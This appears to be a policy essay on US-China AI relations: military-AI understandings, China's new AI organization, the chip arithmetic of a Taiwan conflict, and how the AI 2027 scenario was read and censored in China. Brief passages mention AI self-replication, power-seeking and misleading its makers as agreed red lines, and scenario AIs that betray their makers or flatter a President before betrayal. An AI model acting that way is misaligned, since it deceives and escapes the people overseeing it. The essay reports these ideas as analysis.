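Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is much broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

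Neither government has said how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do, since an officer who approved every one of a machine's recommendations would still be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on those recommendations.

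Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two would negotiate them.

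### A new organization in Shanghai

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues. The members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. The organization is based in Shanghai and aims to give developing countries training, computing power and data. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

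Graylin thinks Beijing means the organization to compete with the United Nations' process, which began in Geneva earlier that month. But the organization's programme closely matches a fund the UN has proposed, so he would rather Western countries took part as observers than boycotted it. Many governments seem to want what the organization offers. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN process, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own AI capacity.

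The organization is a poor place to negotiate a freeze because the country with the most advanced AI isn't a member. Its reported agenda also focuses on spreading AI, so the organization is better evidence of Chinese ambition than of Chinese fear.

### Unofficial talks and the calls to slow down

Scientists have agreed on much more than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, backed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of these. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants discussed emergency plans and ways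 for countries to verify such limits.

The signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments. Still, China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, also warned of AI that replicates itself and seeks power. Chinese officials may have taken the idea from these scientists or from the same research. Either way, a Chinese negotiator would already have heard of the danger.

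The Chinese response to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 was much less friendly. *China Daily* suspected that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the other American executives wanted to preserve American dominance. This suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic's *2028* had argued earlier that year for a longer American lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably take *2028* and the calls for a slowdown together as an offer to stop the race with America in front.

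If Beijing had mainly feared falling further behind, it should have welcomed the proposal and asked for terms. It may not have trusted the people making it, or it may have thought that China was catching up. (The proposal also came from companies, and the American government had not endorsed it.)

### Reasons for distrust

Americans who doubt Beijing's motives can point to the requests Chinese contacts made at the 2026 World AI Conference. The most frequent was for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted that its listing is permanent. The contacts also wanted access to the chip manufacturer TSMC. None of this would slow AI down, and access to TSMC would speed up China's progress considerably.

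Several people volunteered their support for an international standard for AI safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. At a session on AGI cooperation, participants suggested copying the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to help the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters. The AI version would start with shared definitions of an incident and thresholds for reporting one. Graylin concedes that Beijing gives up little by making overtures, but he thinks they could create new ways for each side to check on the other.

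Cheating is a more serious worry. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Chips can be counted in principle, but smuggling has made China's stock very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies that the country had the equivalent of about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An inspector who confirmed that the equivalent of 1.5 million were switched off would not know whether that was nearly all of China's stock or only a little over half.

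People on the Chinese side told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Washington had reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 in 2025, and it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It had also just signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

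American officials have been open about wanting to stay ahead. In a speech, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied in December that Washington wanted the "strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power (The Korea Times, 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*). Even a modest military agreement on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

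### A willing China and a refusing America?

AI 2027 is closer to the record on America than on China. The Trump administration wants to keep its lead and rejects rules that would slow its companies down, much like the US government in the story. But the real administration has been more willing to talk. It has already agreed to an incident channel, while the two governments in AI 2027 sign nothing until 2028.

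China has repeatedly asked for talks. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that on 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, again called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI. China has also sought a bigger role for the UN and fewer restrictions on its companies. But public accounts of these dealings contain nothing like the General Secretary's offer of major concessions in return for a pause.

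The scenario could still be right about 2027. Its General Secretary makes his offer when American AI is speeding up research and pulling away from China's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is now close enough to believe it can catch up. If McGuire is right, China has little reason to want a freeze yet, and it might ask for one only after losing hope of winning.

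China's willingness to negotiate would also depend on the form of the limits. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it into a race. If so, Beijing might accept a ban on the most dangerous research more readily than a cap on all computing power, which would also hold back its factories and hospitals. DeepSeek and the other companies that want AGI would presumably object to either.

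The claim that no agreement would arrive in time seems much more plausible than the claim that China cannot be bargained with, which none of this evidence supports. The agreement to set up an alert channel came 28 months after the Geneva talks. In AI 2027, only about three months pass between China's first approach and the President's refusal to stop. Frightened governments might move faster, but they would still have to agree on what to limit and find out how many chips China has.

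## Would a China that is losing the AI race attack Taiwan?

In the scenarios, if China can neither catch up nor persuade the Americans to stop, it can still attack Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from there, so an attack could cut American companies off from them. But based on the numbers in AI 2027, this would probably come too late to help China, and American intelligence agencies don't think China plans to invade in 2027.

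### Taiwan in the scenarios

AI 2027 brings up Taiwan four times:

- Mid-2026: Some Party members discuss a blockade or a full invasion to cancel out the West's advantage in chips.
- February 2027: After the theft of Agent-2 and the American cyberattacks that follow, both countries move forces around the island to show that they are serious.
- August 2027: Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips.
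- December 2027, in the slowdown ending: China's leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. They "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway".

China doesn't invade Taiwan in either ending. The word "anyway" suggests that China was preparing for reasons other than AI, and that AI only made the preparations more urgent.

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026. It had always planned to invade, but it moves the date forward by a year or two because it can't keep up using old and smuggled chips. The United States stays out, partly because it no longer imports many Taiwanese chips. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant before the Chinese can take it. China and the United States start building replacements that will take more than four years, and the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain can keep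 for itself. Nobody can add much compute for five years, which is a large part of why superhuman AI doesn't arrive. In Dean's 2032 story, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, after the United States sabotages its AI projects.

### TSMC's place in the supply of AI chips

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company that produces chips at the scale and precision frontier AI needs. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to Vision of Humanity figures that are at least a couple of years old.

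Many people have thought that a "silicon shield" protects Taiwan, because China also needs Taiwan's chips and would lose them in a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls are weakening the shield, since China has less to lose if Washington has already cut it off. This is true of the best AI chips, though not entirely, because smuggled and imported chips still make up a large part of China's stock. It is much less true of ordinary chips, because TSMC was making 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets and Chinese factories assemble many phones.

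TSMC's factories in Arizona give the United States some protection. The company opened an advanced plant there in late 2024, began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including some for Nvidia, and has committed over $100 billion to expanding. But as of August 2025, those chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the United States was less independent than the share of chips TSMC makes in Arizona suggests. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

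A Chinese government worried about AI could attack Taiwan to gain TSMC's factories for itself, to keep American companies from using them, or to take the island while American AI is still too weak to prevent it.

### Taking the factories

Capturing TSMC is the least promising of these aims. Its plants make their best chips with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and ASML would presumably stop supplying parts and repairs. The plants also need imported materials and thousands of engineers who know how to run them.

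*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, points out that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that few people hold. China would have trouble getting these people to cooperate after a war, and the plants might not survive it anyway, since either side could destroy them.

Some American writers are more worried that China would capture TSMC. The Washington Times (2026) argues that control of advanced chip production would give Beijing enormous leverage in AI, and that weakness in advanced packaging is part of what has stalled China. But China is already strong in packaging. Capturing TSMC would help it with processor dies, but not with its shortage of memory.

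A threat might get China more than an invasion would. The forum post suggests that Beijing could impose a blockade or take some outlying islands, then offer to back down in return for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. This fits what China already wants, since Chinese contacts at the 2026 World AI Conference asked for access to TSMC. But Washington might respond to a blockade by tightening the controls.

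### Denying them to the United States

Cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips would be easier for China than capturing the plants, because it would only have to wreck them or stop shipments from leaving. But American companies would keep the chips they had already installed.

AI 2027 gives American companies 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China 10%, a ratio of seven to one. (The real ratio at the end of 2025 was similar, by Epoch AI's figures for China and the five largest American owners.) According to a note in the scenario, the Centralized Development Zone has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, or 60% of China's compute. These figures imply that China has about 8.3 million H100 equivalents and American companies about 58 million, a gap of about 50 million.

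To see how long China would need to close that gap, assume that:

- American companies get no new chips at all
- every chip that either country already has survives the war and keeps working
- China gets no more imported or smuggled chips and relies on its own production.

The table uses two starting points for that production. The lower, 0.9 million H100e a year, is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's real output in 2026. The higher, 2.4 million, is a rough figure for the scenario's China, which adds about 4.6 million H100e a year between mid-2026 and August 2027. A little over half of the chips it added in the previous year came from Huawei.

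| China's output in the first year | Growth in output | American lead after 20 months | Time for China to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million H100e | None | 5.9 times | Over 50 years |
| 0.9 million H100e | Doubles every year | 5.6 times | About 6 years |
| 2.4 million H100e | None | 4.7 times | About 21 years |
| 2.4 million H100e | Doubles every year | 4.2 times | About 4½ years |
| 2.4 million H100e | Triples every year | 3.8 times | A little over 3 years |

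*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the 20 months as an estimate of how long other chipmakers would need to catch up with TSMC. If that is right, American companies would start growing again while still about four to six times ahead. The post also cites a much gloomier prediction that the world's output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In that case China would have time to catch up, but only if its own factories kept expanding through a war and the collapse of the chip industry.

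The first assumption is very generous to China. If TSMC makes a little over 80% of American AI chips, nearly a fifth come from somewhere else. Suppose that American companies would otherwise have doubled their stock in the following year, adding 58 million H100e. A fifth of that is about 12 million, or five times China's output even at the higher starting point. The gap would widen at first, so denial has to be almost complete to work at all. (Over several years, on the other hand, many of the older American chips would fail, which would help China.)

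A war over Taiwan would also endanger China's own compute. In the scenario, the White House has already asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers, and a war would make the attack easier to justify. If the Americans destroyed the Centralized Development Zone, China would have 3.3 million H100e left, and the United States would go from having seven times China's compute to about 17 times.

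Beijing's biggest problem is probably that an attack would come too late. In the race ending, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 to an AI far beyond human genius by mid-2028. A halt in chip deliveries from August 2027 would hurt, but most of the chips that make this progress possible are already running in American data centers. An attack in mid-2026 would do far more damage, because the world then has the equivalent of about 25 million H100 chips, less than a third of what it has in August 2027. But in mid-2026 the General Secretary has only just been persuaded that AGI matters, and he is not yet frightened enough to fight over chips.

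### Attacking before it is too late

China might also attack Taiwan because it expects American AI to make a later attack impossible. If the United States were about to build an AI that could disable Chinese weapons and communications, Beijing might think this was its last chance to take the island, even if the war did nothing for its chip supply or its own AI. American officials in AI 2027 wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and Chinese officials could ask the same question.

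Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a different deadline. Once TSMC's foreign factories can supply the United States, cutting off Taiwan will do less to slow American AI, so a government with that aim would have a reason to act before about 2030. They add that the Party Congress in late 2027 may be Xi Jinping's last as leader, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

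They treat this cautiously. They call Taiwan fundamentally a political issue for China and think it is debatable whether Xi believes AGI is close. They also list reasons for him to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and a lack of recent combat experience.

For leaders who share the scenario's view of AI, acting early makes more sense than either motive involving chips. But Taiwan is a strange target if the danger is an AI running in American data centers. Sabotaging those data centers would be more direct and might not require a war. AI 2027 refers to a report that compares this situation to nuclear deterrence, with each side able to stop the other from pulling ahead. The General Secretary could still decide to both sabotage the data centers and attack Taiwan, especially if he wanted Taiwan for other reasons.

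Scholars disagree about whether an AGI race would make war more likely in general. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how such a race could cause instability, but also one by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### Exercises, intelligence and war games

China has kept up heavy military pressure on Taiwan. In late December 2025 it held "Justice Mission 2025", its sixth major round of exercises around the island since 2022. Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* reports that China closed off five zones around Taiwan for live firing. Chinese forces also practised sealing off Keelung and Kaohsiung, two of Taiwan's main ports. Taiwan's stock market rose to a record that morning.

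Frequent operations like these could hide the start of a real attack. In June 2026 Taiwan began a rapid deployment drill, and its officials said they would have less time to respond to a crisis because Chinese ships and aircraft were now active nearby so often (Chung, 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*). Another surge followed in October and November. Yang (2026) thinks it was probably several operations that happened to overlap, not one coordinated exercise (*What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*).

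The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, published in March 2026, concluded that China did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the assessment said Chinese officials knew an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure.

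Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that a few months earlier, the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. Both statements can be true, since an army can prepare for a war its leaders haven't decided to start. But there are reasons not to rely too heavily on the newer one. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the public version didn't explain its reasoning and came out as Trump was taking a softer line on China. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understate China's strategy towards Taiwan.

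Judging by war games, an invasion would probably fail. For a study published in 2023, CSIS simulated a 2026 invasion two dozen times. Taiwan, the United States and Japan held the island in most of the games, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In 2025, CSIS published the results of 26 games about a blockade. It found that a blockade would be risky for China and could bring it large losses, because the fighting tended to escalate. These results depend heavily on the United States joining in, which it does not do in the "Optimistic" timeline.

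A blockade would also be expensive even if nobody fired a shot. Vision of Humanity puts the worldwide cost at $2.7 trillion and expects China's economy to shrink by about 7% in the first year. A government desperate enough to catch up in AI might accept that loss, but it would then have less money for chips and data centers.

### Who treats AI as a reason for war?

Americans make most of the explicit arguments that link AI to an attack on Taiwan. Defense One (2025), reporting on a hearing about AGI, wrote that China's harassment of Taiwan looks even more menacing if its government expects AGI within four years, but most of Beijing's influential advisers reportedly doubt that AGI is close. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who make the argument at greatest length, quote Chinese executives who complain about a shortage of chips, but no Chinese official or strategist who calls AI a reason to attack.

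China gives different reasons in public. A military spokesman described the December exercises as a warning to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to "external interference forces". The exercises came 11 days after the United States announced its largest ever arms sale to Taiwan, and after Japan's prime minister suggested that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack.

One motive in the American assessment could involve AI. Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that China wants to keep the option of force partly to counter what it sees as American efforts to use Taiwan to contain its rise. Chinese leaders may well see chip controls as part of that containment. They could also be discussing AI and Taiwan in private, since they would have little reason to publicize a plan to cut off America's chip supply.

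Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, which also depends on TSMC. This is evidence against the idea that China would fight to get chips. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that China would attack to keep chips from its rivals, because a country learning to live without TSMC's chips would have less to lose by destroying the supply.

### A war that starts for other reasons

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could attack Taiwan before its leaders take AGI seriously, so most AI forecasters are wrong to assume that any such war would be about AI. China's leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and Xi may want unification as his legacy.

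The post cites odds from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. Bettors there gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The author thought the first figure was a bit high and had bet accordingly. The odds predate June 2026, so some of the period they covered has already passed without an invasion. The odds probably don't count a blockade.

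Politics in Taiwan could also push Beijing towards force. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of 22 top local posts in November 2026, up from five in 2022. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha 2026) says this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections. If Chinese leaders stop believing that Taiwanese voters will ever accept unification, they will have less reason to wait, regardless of how the AI race is going.

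It is hard to say which country would gain in AI from such a war. Both would lose Taiwanese chips, and Washington would almost certainly end legal chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona, once it could package the chips outside Taiwan, and whatever the American chipmaker Intel could produce. China's own factories would probably keep running unless they were bombed.

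A chip shortage would slow AI down, which might give researchers more time to make it safe. But if either side's leaders came to believe in AGI during the fighting, the post predicts secret crash programmes, attacks on data centers and little opportunity for safety research. A developer that found signs of misalignment would then have even more trouble persuading its government to stop than OpenBrain's researchers do in AI 2027.

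## How are these stories read in China, and do they feed the race they describe?

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal an American model, and in one of the two endings the Communist Party loses power. Even so, people in China could open the scenario's website in April 2025 without using a VPN to get around the country's internet blocks. Chinese-language posts about the scenario appeared within a day, but several left China out of the story.

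### What Chinese retellings left out

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looks at nine pieces from the first few days after the launch:

| Piece | Where it appeared | China's part in the story | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Removed | Unknown |
| Discussion thread | Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Discussed openly | 155,480 views |
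| Video walkthrough | Bilibili, a video site | Mostly kept | 105 views |
| Interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander | Bilibili | Stops before the section on China | 844 views |
| Post by an account linked to Peking University | Weibo | A brief mention of the race | Unknown |
| Liu Wei's essay | His own blog | Kept | Unknown |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, a site for programmers | Kept, including Taiwan | 24 views |
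| Liu Pangpang's post | Tencent News | Removed, except for one line | 1 like, 1 comment |
| Short summary | Yumiok, a small website | Removed | Unknown |

So four of the nine dropped all or nearly all of it, one mentioned it in passing, and four kept most of it.

The news article is the only one from mainstream media. Its timeline jumps from early 2026 to late 2026 and then to March 2027, skipping the General Secretary's change of mind and the theft of Agent-2. It also dates Agent-2's first appearance to March, a month after China steals it in the original.

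Some writers found ways to keep the sensitive parts. Liu Wei called China "East Big" and described the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers. The Juejin author labelled all of it science fiction. The man who made the video walkthrough kept most of the scenes with China but skipped the 2030 protests.

The study finds that less regulated platforms kept more. This is only roughly true, since Yumiok, a small site, cut everything, while the frankest discussion was a thread on Zhihu, one of China's big platforms. That thread also had far more views than any other piece with a known count, which fits badly with the study's remark that engagement was low everywhere.

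Nine pieces published within a few days can't show how China received the scenario. Several give its length as 76 pages when it has 71, so the writers were probably copying from one another rather than making independent decisions. Some of the cuts may also not be censorship. The Bilibili interview is the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, and the missing part includes a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which a censor would have no reason to remove.

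*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* attributes the cuts mostly to self-censorship, and suggests that outsiders watch for changes in censorship. If Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently and issue an official line. Censorship is a noisy signal of Beijing's view of AGI, though, because a cautious editor would cut a story in which the Party falls regardless of that view, and the censors may have ignored the website because few people visited it.

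### Complaints from readers

Many people in the Zhihu thread objected to China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by the commenter's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of the company. Others suspected the scenario was meant to influence American policy. Hu Yiming, a contributor, placed it in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and questioned its treatment of chip controls. One user, though, took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. A few responded by urging their own government to be tougher on the United States or to take Taiwan.

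People who work on AI policy in China have since criticised American race talk more generally. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that such talk "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She also thinks China's approach of spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data, fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, Chinese restraint is partly practical and might not outlast the chip shortage. Officials have been blunter, and in September 2026 the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

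### Does the portrayal rest on stereotype?

*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) makes an academic criticism similar to the Zhihu complaints, examining anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race. The article came out before AI 2027, so we have to check the scenario's text to see whether the criticism applies.

Nobody in AI 2027 has a name, so names don't help in comparing how it portrays the two sides. It gives them fairly similar motives. China's General Secretary at first prefers factories to software, changes his mind because he fears falling behind, and later fears the AI too. In August 2027 the two governments reason in much the same way about what a small lead could mean. The Americans also hack and plan air strikes, and in the hopeful ending their AI helps to bring down a foreign government.

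Doubts and private feelings are divided much less evenly between the two sides. The President worries that the AIs are flattering him before they betray him, as people have done. OpenBrain's researchers work themselves to exhaustion because they know these are the last months in which their work will matter. DeepCent's researchers must be going through something similar, but no scene shows it. The Chinese characters who hesitate are mostly leaders and planners, and they hesitate over strategy, such as when to steal a model.

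The spies are the part of AI 2027 most open to the charge. The scenario puts "legions of CCP spies" inside OpenBrain but shows no loyal Chinese-born researchers, who are common in real American laboratories. When security tightens, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some non-Americans. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, because the last remaining spy is not a Chinese national. Chinese espionage against American AI is also real, as the conviction of Google engineer Linwei Ding shows, so a forecast that left it out would be worse.

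The stories also describe China as needing to wake up. AI 2027 has a chapter called "China Wakes Up", Romeo Dean has China waking up to its poor lithography, and Aschenbrenner expected the Party to wake up to AGI. Liu Pangpang kept this one line about China in his Tencent post and asked, with a smiley, whether the country hadn't woken up ahead of schedule. He had a point, since Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017. The wake-up image presents China as reacting to American ideas, and DeepCent fits it. The company does impressive work with few chips, but OpenBrain never learns anything from it, whereas real American developers can read and use DeepSeek's methods.

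The charge is therefore fair about whose thoughts and feelings the reader sees and which characters have the ideas, but its claim about motive is weak. Some of the imbalance probably comes from ignorance more than prejudice, since American writers know far more about life in a San Francisco laboratory than in one in Hangzhou.

### From story to policy to race

An unfair portrayal could also be dangerous if it made itself true. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already warned that talk of a race carries risks of its own, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Applied to the scenarios, the argument goes like this:

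1. A story persuades people in Washington that China is racing to build AGI.
2. Washington loosens its safety rules and tightens its chip controls to stay ahead.
3. Beijing sees this and concludes that it must race too.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. But he had already told the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before the story appeared, that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Most of the relevant policy also came before the story. American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 plan, the main chip controls from 2022, and the repeal of Biden's AI order from January 2025. Takeover stories may have made the race seem more vivid and urgent, but it is hard to name a decision they changed.

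Companies and politicians regularly invoke competition with China when they want fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from Washington. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". That month the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. In its advice to the government, OpenAI described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer reports that a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the fund says would help China gain AI superiority.

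This shows that people use the argument, but it is harder to show that the argument works. The ban on state laws, for example, never took effect. Companies would also lobby against regulation if China had no AI industry, though they would have to give a different reason.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. He argues that a lead gained this way wouldn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures come from public tests, which tend to overstate Chinese models' abilities. In AI 2027, a lead of a few months amounts to years of research, so his argument holds only if AI progress stays much slower than in the scenario.

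The effect on chip controls is less predictable, because belief in a race with China has supported both restricting chips and selling them. Biden's officials believed in a race to AGI and restricted chips to win it. Trump's officials also talk of a race, but David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent. Washington has swung between the two policies ever since.

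The evidence is weakest for the last step, from American policy to a Chinese race. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Abiri thinks that the fear of falling behind holds back regulation in China as well. Beijing softened its draft rules for generative AI in 2023, but it was reacting to ChatGPT, which had made Chinese companies look slow, rather than to a speech or a story.

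The race itself hasn't followed. After nine years of American talk of a race and four years of chip controls, China still has no national AGI project, and it has turned away chips that would have helped it build one. Washington could still provoke a race, as Rendall and colleagues fear, and Chinese leaders now describe AI as a field of rivalry.

Talk of an AI race with China can do harm even if China isn't racing, because it makes cooperation politically harder. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. This effect on cooperation is better documented than the stories' role in causing a race, but it didn't prevent talks. By September,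 Bessent was leading AI talks with China.

### Can a story about a race warn against one?

AI 2027 tells a story that its authors have said they hope doesn't come true, and in one ending the race kills everyone. One of its listed lessons is that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. Some readers drew that lesson. Abiri cites the scenario to argue against deregulation, and the Juejin post, which had 24 readers, explained that competition pushes both countries to ignore warning signs.

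But Chinese officials would read the warning differently, because their government loses in both endings. An American official could conclude from the hopeful ending that a country with enough chips can pause without falling behind. A Chinese official who believed the story would conclude that falling behind is fatal, which is a reason to seek a treaty early but also a reason to race.

Chinese leaders had their own reasons for wanting independence, at least in chips. They set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 then showed them how vulnerable they were. All of this happened before Kokotajlo published his first scenario. Later controls surely added to the pressure, but Beijing would be building up Huawei and SMIC even if nobody had written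 about an AI takeover.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the two countries instead make a deal that each can verify. They ban runaway self-improvement by AI and spend a cautious decade on alignment. Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly. Axios reports that Kokotajlo wants these companies to be open about everything except the model weights. Semafor notes that the plan has already drawn criticism from people who reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

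In this story China helps stop the race, so if such stories influence governments, this one should make a deal slightly more likely. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to expect this, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.
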